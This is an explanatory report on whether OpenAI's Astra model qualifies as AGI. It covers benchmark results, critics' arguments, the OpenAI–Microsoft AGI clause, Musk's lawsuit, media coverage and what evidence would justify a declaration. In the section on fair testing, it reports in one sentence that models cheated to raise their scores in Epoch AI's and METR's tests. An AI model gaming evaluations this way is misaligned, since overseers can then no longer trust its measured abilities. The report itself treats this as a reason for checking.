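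People still cost less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games.

Astra was also not the only model to achieve near-perfect play. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Anyone who takes Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI would have to consider the same verdict for Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness. They would also have to accept that a model can be AGI in one harness and fall well short in another.

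### What the critics find missing

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although it described the model as a "step-function change" in ability. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it had already warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of human life lacks. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra earned less than two-thirds of the available score.

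Gary Marcus was blunter. He replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had set out his reasons more fully before Astra existed as a product, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a direct reply to the *Nature* commentary that he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro.

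They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the context that makes real work hard. Developers also train on material that resembles the benchmarks, so scores rise faster than usefulness. And similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment they cite, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons understand what a person is in the way we do.

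How an AI system works matters to whoever hires it, because no test covers everything and the process helps predict what happens outside the test. A defender of AI could disagree, arguing that if a system does everything a competent person does, how it does so concerns only scientists. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, however, describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The ratings alone would not have revealed this difference, which could matter a great deal in, say, a hospital.

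The economic evidence in their reply is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and surveys in which few companies report large returns. Those figures depend on how fast businesses reorganise as well as on what AI can do. A system with general intelligence could have little effect on productivity for years if companies adopted it slowly.

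Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models are unreliable, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Astra's published results partly support this. The scores listed by AGI Society include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An office worker who failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks would need constant checking.

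Estimates of how often Astra makes things up vary widely between testers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's launch post gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again on the same internal benchmark. This was one of five figures that Fortune found OpenAI had changed after publication. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. The tests differ too much to treat either company's number as Astra's error rate in ordinary use. Still, the drop Artificial Analysis measured is a real improvement, though it leaves a serious weakness.

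Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, might be what separates a language model from AGI. A model's built-in knowledge doesn't change between conversations, so the model relies on notes. Brockman replied that whether a system stores its memories inside the model or in a "scratchpad" was a detail, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. He added that writing things down had gone much further than anyone would have expected two years earlier.

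Brockman is right that people shouldn't require a machine to learn in the human way, but he doesn't settle whether notes are good enough. In ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra could play almost perfectly with its earlier reasoning preserved, it lost at least a third of its score when it had only its notes. Notes must leave out some of what a model has worked out, and the losses could be much greater over six months in a job than over one puzzle. Neither harness tested that, because the games don't require Astra to remember anything for months.

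AGI Society's comparison of 10 September shows that much else remains untested. The society compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, starting from the observation that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its list includes Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which concerns human jobs, as well as benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The society had to use evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it had no direct evaluation of Astra for some other abilities on the list.

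These blanks don't count against Astra as failures would, but they do count against the flat claim that AGI has arrived, because anyone who makes it is claiming to know how the untested abilities would turn out. Some of the blanks also matter only under certain definitions. For example, evidence that a robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen is needed only if AGI includes physical skills.

### Whether Astra can do most paid work

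OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so tests based on real jobs should be the most direct evidence. Two well-known tests of this kind gave very different impressions when they came out in autumn 2025.

OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the model's work with that of another professional, without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's on a little under half of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation and game design. When the index launched, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both results are about a year older than Astra,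 so they don't show how good Astra is, but the reasons for the gap still apply.

In a GDPval task, the model receives clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually has to produce a single document. Its work can win a comparison despite a flaw if the human's work has a worse one. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index often takes a person many hours and involves several kinds of file, and the client needs all of it to work. If a project has ten parts and an agent has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole project right less than 3% of the time (0.7^10), even though it gets seven parts right on average. GDPval also contains much more office writing, and the Remote Labor Index much more design.

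A model can be better than a professional at half the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job. Whether that counts as outperforming humans depends on whether "work" means individual tasks or whole projects.

More recent measurements of Astra are also mixed. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found that it gained around 80 Elo points over its predecessor in long-horizon knowledge work but lost about the same number on a benchmark weighted by economic importance. On the usual version of the Elo scale, Astra would be expected to win about 61% of direct comparisons with the older model on the first measure and lose about the same share on the second.

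In these results, Astra lost to an older AI model, not to human workers, so it could still outperform people at some of this work. But a company that had just built a system better than people at most jobs would hardly expect it to do worse than its predecessor on a test of economically important tasks.

### Whether the question has a useful answer

Even Brockman, who thinks AGI has arrived, treats the term as vague. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes a report from the launch briefing in which Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that no contract depended on the term anymore and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

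Fortune reports that Brockman originally predicted AGI would arrive in one big moment but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. He told Stratechery that people at OpenAI had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, and "it hasn't played out like that at all". According to Siegler, Altman suggested that people would look back on Astra's launch as the moment when AGI arrived. Siegler himself doubts there will ever be a single moment when everything changes.

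The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this observation into an argument in 2025. They argued that AGI will not be an event that people can recognize without a definition, as the first atomic bomb explosion was. AI affects the world through products and habits that take years to spread, and no particular level of ability sets off the effects by itself. A hospital manager who hears that a company has built AGI doesn't learn whether the system can read scans safely, what it costs or who is liable for its mistakes, so the announcement gives the manager no reason to do anything differently.

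The stock market's response to Huang fits this view, but it is weak evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported three days after his post that investors didn't care. They may have disbelieved Huang, or they may have expected the news and already bought the shares.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) objects to AGI as a goal. It argues that the term makes researchers who want different things appear to agree, and that it hides choices about values behind what sounds like a technical target. Experiments can't settle whether a definition should give more weight to mathematics or to caring for the sick, because the answer depends on what people want machines to do. The paper recommends that researchers name specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them.

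People disagree on whether to judge AGI by exam results, speed of learning, wages or all three. This is a worse problem than a vague boundary, which many useful words have. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are plainly bald, and people who argue about baldness agree that hair is what counts. Arguments about the boundary of AGI would no longer matter much if a system could do every job at least as well as the best people.

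A gradual change can also have large effects, so AI progress is still worth tracking even if there is no single moment when AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines the usefulness of declaring that AGI has been reached, but it doesn't address the narrower question of whether a given system can now do a given task.

This answer is also convenient for developers. Brockman avoided making a formal claim when reporters asked for one, but ended the same briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI got the publicity of an AGI claim without having to meet any standard for it. The Next Web points out that the company's launch posts avoided the term and listed benchmark results instead. Outsiders can at least check those results.

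### One model under three definitions

The table applies three definitions to Astra as it stood in September.

| Definition of AGI | Relevant evidence | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin and colleagues: conversation plus expert-level ability in several fields | 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath tier; records on science tests; skilled use of varied software | Yes |
| ARC Prize: can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness; most other skills untested | Not shown |
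| OpenAI's Charter: highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a computer-use test; mixed results on paid work; no evidence for physical jobs | Not shown |

The "yes" in the top row is awkward for Huang because Chen, Belkin and colleagues thought that earlier models already qualified in February. By their standard, Astra is a better AGI but not the first. Brockman's suggestion that the previous model might have been AGI fits their view more easily.

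Using a different harness wouldn't change the verdict in the ARC Prize row, because even a perfect score would cover only one type of skill. New results on paid work wouldn't change the verdict in the top row either, because the *Nature* commentary doesn't require AI to outperform people at most jobs. Marcus and the four academics could agree on every number in the middle column and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

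### When the goalposts move

People who think AGI has arrived often complain that critics change the standard whenever AI meets it. The reading notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quote the *Nature* commentary, which compares such critics to the defenders of a theory whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success". A theory that always predicts failure just beyond what AI has achieved can never be proved wrong, so it explains nothing.

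ARC Prize shows how a critic can avoid this. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve. Astra needed fewer, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong. It then said it was working on the next generation of tests. ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it kept the same definition of AGI when it changed the tests, so this wasn't a retreat.

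Replacing a test can be reasonable, because a surprising pass sometimes shows that the test was poor. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system has general intelligence, and that a system with general intelligence would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If only 5% of systems without it would pass, a pass raises your estimate to about 68%. If you then learn that a specialised program can pass by using a trick, so that 60% of systems without general intelligence would pass, the same result raises your estimate only to about 15%. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors make a similar point about the Turing test. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

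A critic who can add requirements after seeing the scores can conclude "not AGI" whatever the scores are, so that conclusion carries no information. The same is true of a supporter who picks a definition afterwards. If there are ten definitions, and a system that isn't AGI has an independent 20% chance of seeming to meet each one, there is an 89% chance that it will seem to meet at least one. Reporting only that success, even accurately, would not support the claim that the system is AGI.

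Each side has accused the other of this. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that claims of AGI depend on redefining a term that originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Their criticism is fair for definitions based only on benchmark scores. But the Turing test, which is the lowest level of evidence in the *Nature* commentary, dates from 1950 and is far older than the term AGI, so using it is hardly a recent weakening of the standard.

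Forrester makes the opposite accusation against Marcus. Marcus helped develop the definition with ten domains of mental ability, but in September he used ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, and Forrester thinks several of those look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus had already published the bet, which is about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, so he didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra. But he did choose between two existing standards after seeing what Astra could do. Someone who suspects him of picking the harder one could ask him to say now which result, on which standard, would change his mind. Huang and Brockman could likewise say what result would have persuaded them that Astra was not AGI.

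## Who may declare AGI, and what a declaration has meant

From 2019 until April 2026, contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft made part of their relationship depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. This is the only well-documented case in which declaring AGI had legal force. Microsoft could have lost money and access to technology if OpenAI had formally declared AGI in 2025. When Huang and Brockman called Astra AGI a year later, in September 2026, nobody's legal rights changed.

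### How the clause began

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the announcement and explains that it implied Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, since one investor would not control AGI's commercial use.

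The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it uses the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, so the Charter's vagueness carried over into a commercial agreement. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such an achievement before the system was in use, or while legal and ethical concerns were slowing its adoption. If an AI read X-rays better than radiologists but the law didn't yet let hospitals use it, OpenAI could have argued that the AI outperformed people at valuable work, and Microsoft could have replied that it had not yet done any such work.

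Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on the judgement of OpenAI's directors, and OpenAI stood to gain if those rights ended.

### The $100 billion test

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly made the condition more definite. The Information described it in December 2024, using documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to the documents, that total was about $100 billion.

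The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to the Charter's definition. If that is right, a system had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn the required profit. A trading program that made $100 billion but could do nothing else would not have qualified as AGI.

The word "ability" leaves a lot of room for argument. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, AGI was many years away under the contract, however capable the models became. But if a forecast could show the ability to make them, OpenAI might have claimed to meet the test on the day it launched a system expected to earn $10 billion a year, even though that system would take ten years to earn the full $100 billion.

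The profit test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of intelligence. It would have stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before Microsoft could realistically expect its full return. The Information's source also said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Microsoft may therefore have had less to lose by then than the original clause suggests.

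The two companies still disagreed about the clause. OODA Loop, a news service, summarised a report that OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. The executives' confidence is hard to reconcile with a test that required $100 billion in actual profits, since OpenAI was losing money. They may have thought the test was about ability, or they may have been talking about technical progress and not the contract.

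### The panel that would verify a declaration

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a compromise on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would lose less from such a declaration than under the earlier terms. The companies changed the terms again six months later.

| Microsoft's interest | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
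|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; the licence is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not covered in the announcement |

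Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was probably the largest sum at stake. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, gives the rate as 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion, and a verified AGI declaration would have ended such payments for later years. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have benefited from roughly $2.7 billion of that saving as a shareholder, but it would still have been far better off without a declaration.

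One provision, however, gave Microsoft a reason to want a declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay under a set limit on computing power. A declaration would apparently have lifted that limit. The limit was well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so it would have mattered only later.

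Under the published terms, the panel could stop a premature declaration of AGI but couldn't stop OpenAI from delaying one. The process began when OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI didn't announce any way for Microsoft or the panel to start it. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the consequences of AGI by not declaring it.

It is unclear whether the companies ever appointed the panel. OpenAI's announcement didn't name any members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how they would settle a disagreement. There is no sign that OpenAI made a declaration for them to verify. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been reached had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). This shows that the provision was still in force, but not that anyone had been appointed to apply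 it.

It is also unclear what the panel would have judged. If the definition still included the profit test, members would have had to assess financial forecasts as well as AI models, and machine learning experts have no particular skill in predicting OpenAI's profits.

### How the clause ended

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced their next agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive.

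OpenAI's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Quartz explained that Microsoft no longer needed to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI before working out what the companies owed each other.

Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Siegler quotes a report from the same briefing that connects Brockman's answer to the old agreement with Microsoft. The best date for the end of the clause is therefore 27 April 2026. The companies published only a summary of the contract, so a minor provision could still refer to AGI, but Brockman's answer makes it unlikely that anything important does.

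### What Musk asked a court to decide

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to have a judge, rather than the board, decide whether AGI had been reached. He filed a complaint in a California state court in February 2024, asking for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. If he had won, Microsoft could have lost its rights to a model it was already selling, even though OpenAI had never declared it to be AGI. Musk withdrew the case that June and sued again in federal court in August.

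The trial concerned a different question: whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had, as Musk alleged, manipulated him into giving $38 million to a non-profit, then attached a for-profit business to it (Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its promises.

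Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that the Musk trial began on the day the AGI clause ended. The issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the jury didn't have to define AGI, although it came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from detailing the risks of AGI (The Information's coverage of the closing arguments).

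On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft failed too. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact. The court never decided whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI.

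### Who gains from saying it

While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to resist. But a declaration would have started a fight with Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power. In the October 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so the two would have had to keep working together after any dispute. And if the panel had rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have lost credibility without gaining anything.

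Under the April agreement, declaring AGI no longer saves OpenAI any revenue or costs Microsoft any. Before April, a public remark by OpenAI's president, Brockman, that AGI had arrived would have raised questions about whether the board agreed and whether the panel should meet. In September he could make such a remark without affecting any payments.

The remaining effect of a declaration is on customers, employees and investors. Kagi News (2026), a news summary service, connected the AGI claim to OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market flotation, which it put at $850 billion. A company can probably sell its shares for more if investors believe it has built AGI. The flotation is also a reason for careful wording, because American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about facts, and an honestly held opinion is much harder to challenge.

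Tech Trenches points out that Brockman made his remark 129 days after the April agreement. The timing fits the view that OpenAI speaks more freely now that a declaration has no contractual effect, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI had just launched by far its most capable model. Both may have mattered, and the dates alone don't show which mattered more.

### A developer, a panel or a public body

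The argument for letting a developer decide is that it knows the most about its own models. OpenAI, for example, can see how a model was trained, how often it fails and what unreleased versions can do. Outsiders may not even know that a system exists. A developer can also act at once, whereas a panel has to be chosen and briefed.

But knowing the most about a model gives a developer no special authority over what AGI means. When Altman and Pachocki discussed their plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reports, they intended to "define what that means" when they got there, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The danger is that a company that writes the definition after building the system can choose one the system already meets. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest partner, had also objected to AI companies claiming an AGI milestone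 for themselves.

An outside panel is a sensible way to settle a contract question between two companies, because it could examine confidential evidence without having a stake in the revenue. The panel's independence would depend on details that OpenAI and Microsoft never published. If each company chose half the members, for example, they might side with the company that chose them. Even a unanimous verdict would have bound only the two companies and settled only what they owed each other.

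A legislature can give a public body power over every developer, including power to demand evidence, and the body answers to people who have no stake in the company. But it tends to be slower and may know less about the technology, and its leaders may have political reasons to want a particular answer. The law would still have to define AGI, and that definition could be out of date within a year.

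No public body played that role for Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that details of the model's voluntary US government review are not public. Brockman called the review a "standard testing process" but declined to explain how it worked. According to The Next Web, he said the government had asked for no changes. This gives some reassurance about the release, but it isn't a finding that Astra is AGI, and there is no indication that anyone asked the government for one.

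Who should declare AGI depends on what the declaration would trigger. A panel is enough if it affects only a payment between two companies. If it triggers duties for a whole industry, a public body should have the final say, with developers supplying the evidence. In either case, someone has to write the definition before the system arrives. OpenAI's board had no detailed definition when it alone had the power to declare AGI.

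### Reports that a company already has AGI

Rumours that OpenAI secretly has AGI go back at least to September 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that AGI had been "achieved internally". He soon edited the comment to say that he was joking and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment. A screenshot of the original comment alone is therefore misleading, even though it quotes him accurately.

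A more serious report followed that November, after OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that several researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery, and that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Reuters was unable to see the letter, and the model was reportedly solving mathematics problems at primary school level. The report was evidence that some employees were excited or worried about a research result, but not that OpenAI had met any definition of AGI, which none of the sources claimed.

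At that time, readers could use OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as a rough check on the rumours. A genuine declaration of AGI would have put Microsoft's rights in question, and a dispute over such valuable rights would have been hard to keep quiet. The absence of a dispute was a reason to doubt the rumours, although OpenAI could have had a remarkable system and chosen not to declare it. Since April 2026 a declaration has no longer affected the contract, so this check no longer works.

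In August 2026, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an internal system that it "would call AGI" by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, which relays an interview in *Time*. The quoted words are eWeek's paraphrase. The forecast doesn't imply that OpenAI already had such a system. Because the forecast is about what OpenAI will call AGI, the company could make it come true by changing its standards, and outsiders couldn't test an internal system.

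The definition behind the forecast is also uncertain. *Time* cited the Charter, whose test is economically valuable work. But Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing". An AI could invent a new battery material and still be unable to do most people's jobs. For readers to judge the forecast fairly at the end of the year, OpenAI would need to say which standard Altman had in mind and publish evidence of how the system met it.

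### From Brockman's remark to the headlines

At the Astra launch, the same details got lost within hours. Forlini reports that Brockman called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and added that it would be reasonable to call Astra that era's first model if "you want to". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) presented this as a statement by the company, and other outlets went further.

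| Outlet | Its version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times | OpenAI says Astra marks the beginning of the "AGI era" | One executive's view became the company's |
| The Next Web | Brockman says AGI has arrived and that Astra qualifies | The hedge disappeared |
| Kagi News | OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, as the Charter defines it | The remark became a company finding under a specific definition |

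Kagi News's version is the most misleading because it sounds like the result of a test. Brockman didn't say that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials didn't show how Astra would meet that standard. The materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Tech Trenches notes that the omission doesn't prove Astra isn't AGI, and that a high score wouldn't prove it is.

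Even a careful report can change a key word in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Forlini writes that OpenAI once defined it as a system that can do "all" economically valuable work at least as well as people, but OpenAI's Charter requires it to outperform them at "most" such work. An AI that was better than people at 60% of the work and worse at the rest could meet the Charter's definition but not Forlini's.

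The headlines had some basis, because Brockman had also said that he personally believed AGI was here. Axios rightly reported this as his own belief. "OpenAI's president believes AGI is here" would have been an accurate headline, but "OpenAI declares AGI" would not, because Brockman made no formal declaration even when a reporter asked about one.

Altman's comments from the same week make it even harder to attribute a single position to the company. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that, when asked about AGI on a podcast a few days before the launch, he said it was "at best" a "very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

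## What evidence would justify a declaration

OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion over Astra by publishing a test for AGI before the launch and the results alongside it. Companies that announce milestones in automated research could do the same. To convince a sceptic, a company should:

- fix the definition before it sees the result
- use tasks that represent the real work and that the system hasn't seen
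- give people the same tasks under the same conditions
- count all human help and every discarded run
- check for memorisation and cheating
- measure the rate of progress, if the definition refers to it
- let outsiders see the evidence and publish what they find.

### Setting a fair test

Medical researchers register what a drug trial will measure before it starts, so that they can't pick a flattering outcome afterwards. An AI developer could likewise publish its pass mark, its pool of tasks and its rule for unclear results in advance. Altman's 2025 target for the research intern had a deadline but none of these. Without such rules, a company could, for example, count unclear results as failures, as half-successes or not at all. It could also set the minimum task length at one, two or three days, and allow or forbid human help. It would then have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible tests of the same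 data and could claim success if it passed any one of them.

The simplest way to get representative tasks is to draw them at random from everything the staff work on, including jobs that nobody would think of giving to an agent. OpenAI measured only what its researchers chose to delegate. It notes that its chart of success rates also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This removes noisy figures, but it would also hide a type of long task that only 30 researchers had tried. A company can easily get unseen tasks by fixing the rules before the tasks exist, for example by announcing the test in March and drawing the tasks from April's work.

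People fail at research tasks too, so a success rate needs a human baseline. An agent that completes 35% of a set of tasks is fairly close to an intern who completes half of them, but far below one who completes 90%. OpenAI's September report gives no success rate for people. A fair comparison would also give the agent and the people the same instructions, budget and number of attempts.

The amount of human help an agent needs can determine whether it saves time. Suppose a researcher spends an hour briefing an agent and checking its work on a six-hour task, then does the whole task personally if the agent fails. At the 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated for such tasks in October, the researcher spends 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours on average, so the agent saves about an hour. If briefing and checking take two and a half hours and the success rate stays the same, the average is 6.4 hours and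 the agent wastes time.

Models cheated to raise their scores in both Epoch AI's InnovationEval and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, so checks for cheating are essential. Testers can keep one benchmark hidden, read the transcripts and rerun the winning method themselves. Memorisation is harder for outsiders to rule out, because only the developer can search the full training data for the answers.

### Measuring a change in the rate of progress

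OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't require faster progress, but some safety thresholds do. METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. It worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

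METR could get this figure only because it saw unreleased models. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference to newer models that the public couldn't use. People who track only public releases may therefore miss an acceleration for months.

The 1.9 figure includes every cause of faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, but stressed that this was uncertain. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

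Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling, which is well within METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not presenting its official finding, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. So well-informed people can disagree about whether a company has reached a numerical threshold, even with unusually good data.

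Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) adds, in describing its own survey of AI use, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

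### What outsiders can find

A company can misjudge its own evidence without intending to mislead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI R&D accelerating substantially before it is fully automated.

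METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists unpublished material that Anthropic provided, including an internal review of Anthropic's risk report, some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey questions. In November, METR examined a later risk report, from August, and found that the public version understated how much acceleration was occurring, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Someone who read only the public version would probably not have known this.

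METR could produce these reviews because it had access to private data and could publish criticism. An evaluator that can't publish can still improve a company's internal decisions, but the public learns nothing. One that can publish needs access to do much more than point out gaps in the company's account.

### The three claims compared with the standard

| Requirement | OpenAI's research intern | Anthropic's 26% | The "AGI era" remark |
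|---|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed first | Partly: the deadline came first, but the final wording came with the result | Partly: Epoch AI supplied the scale, Anthropic the method | No definition |
| Representative, unseen tasks | Partly: real work, but researchers chose what to delegate | Largely: real work, as far as the records capture it | No tasks specified |
| Human baseline | None | Not needed for a share of work | None |
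| Human help and discarded runs | Partly: OpenAI reported how often some tasks needed help | No: the figure doesn't show how closely people supervised | No count |
| Memorisation and cheating | Memorisation is unlikely, but an AI classifier judged success | An AI system rated the work | No check |
| Faster progress | Not required | Not required | Depends on the definition |
| Outside access | OpenAI measured alone | Anthropic measured the index alone; METR studied its rate of progress | Outsiders tested Astra, but had no criterion for the remark |

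OpenAI could fill most of the gaps in its column with little effort. It could randomly select 100 two- to three-day tasks, give them to agents, and ask researchers outside the project to grade the results and log all help the agents received. At a success rate of 35%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish an agent that sometimes succeeds from one that usually does. Brockman would have to choose a definition before anyone could design a test.

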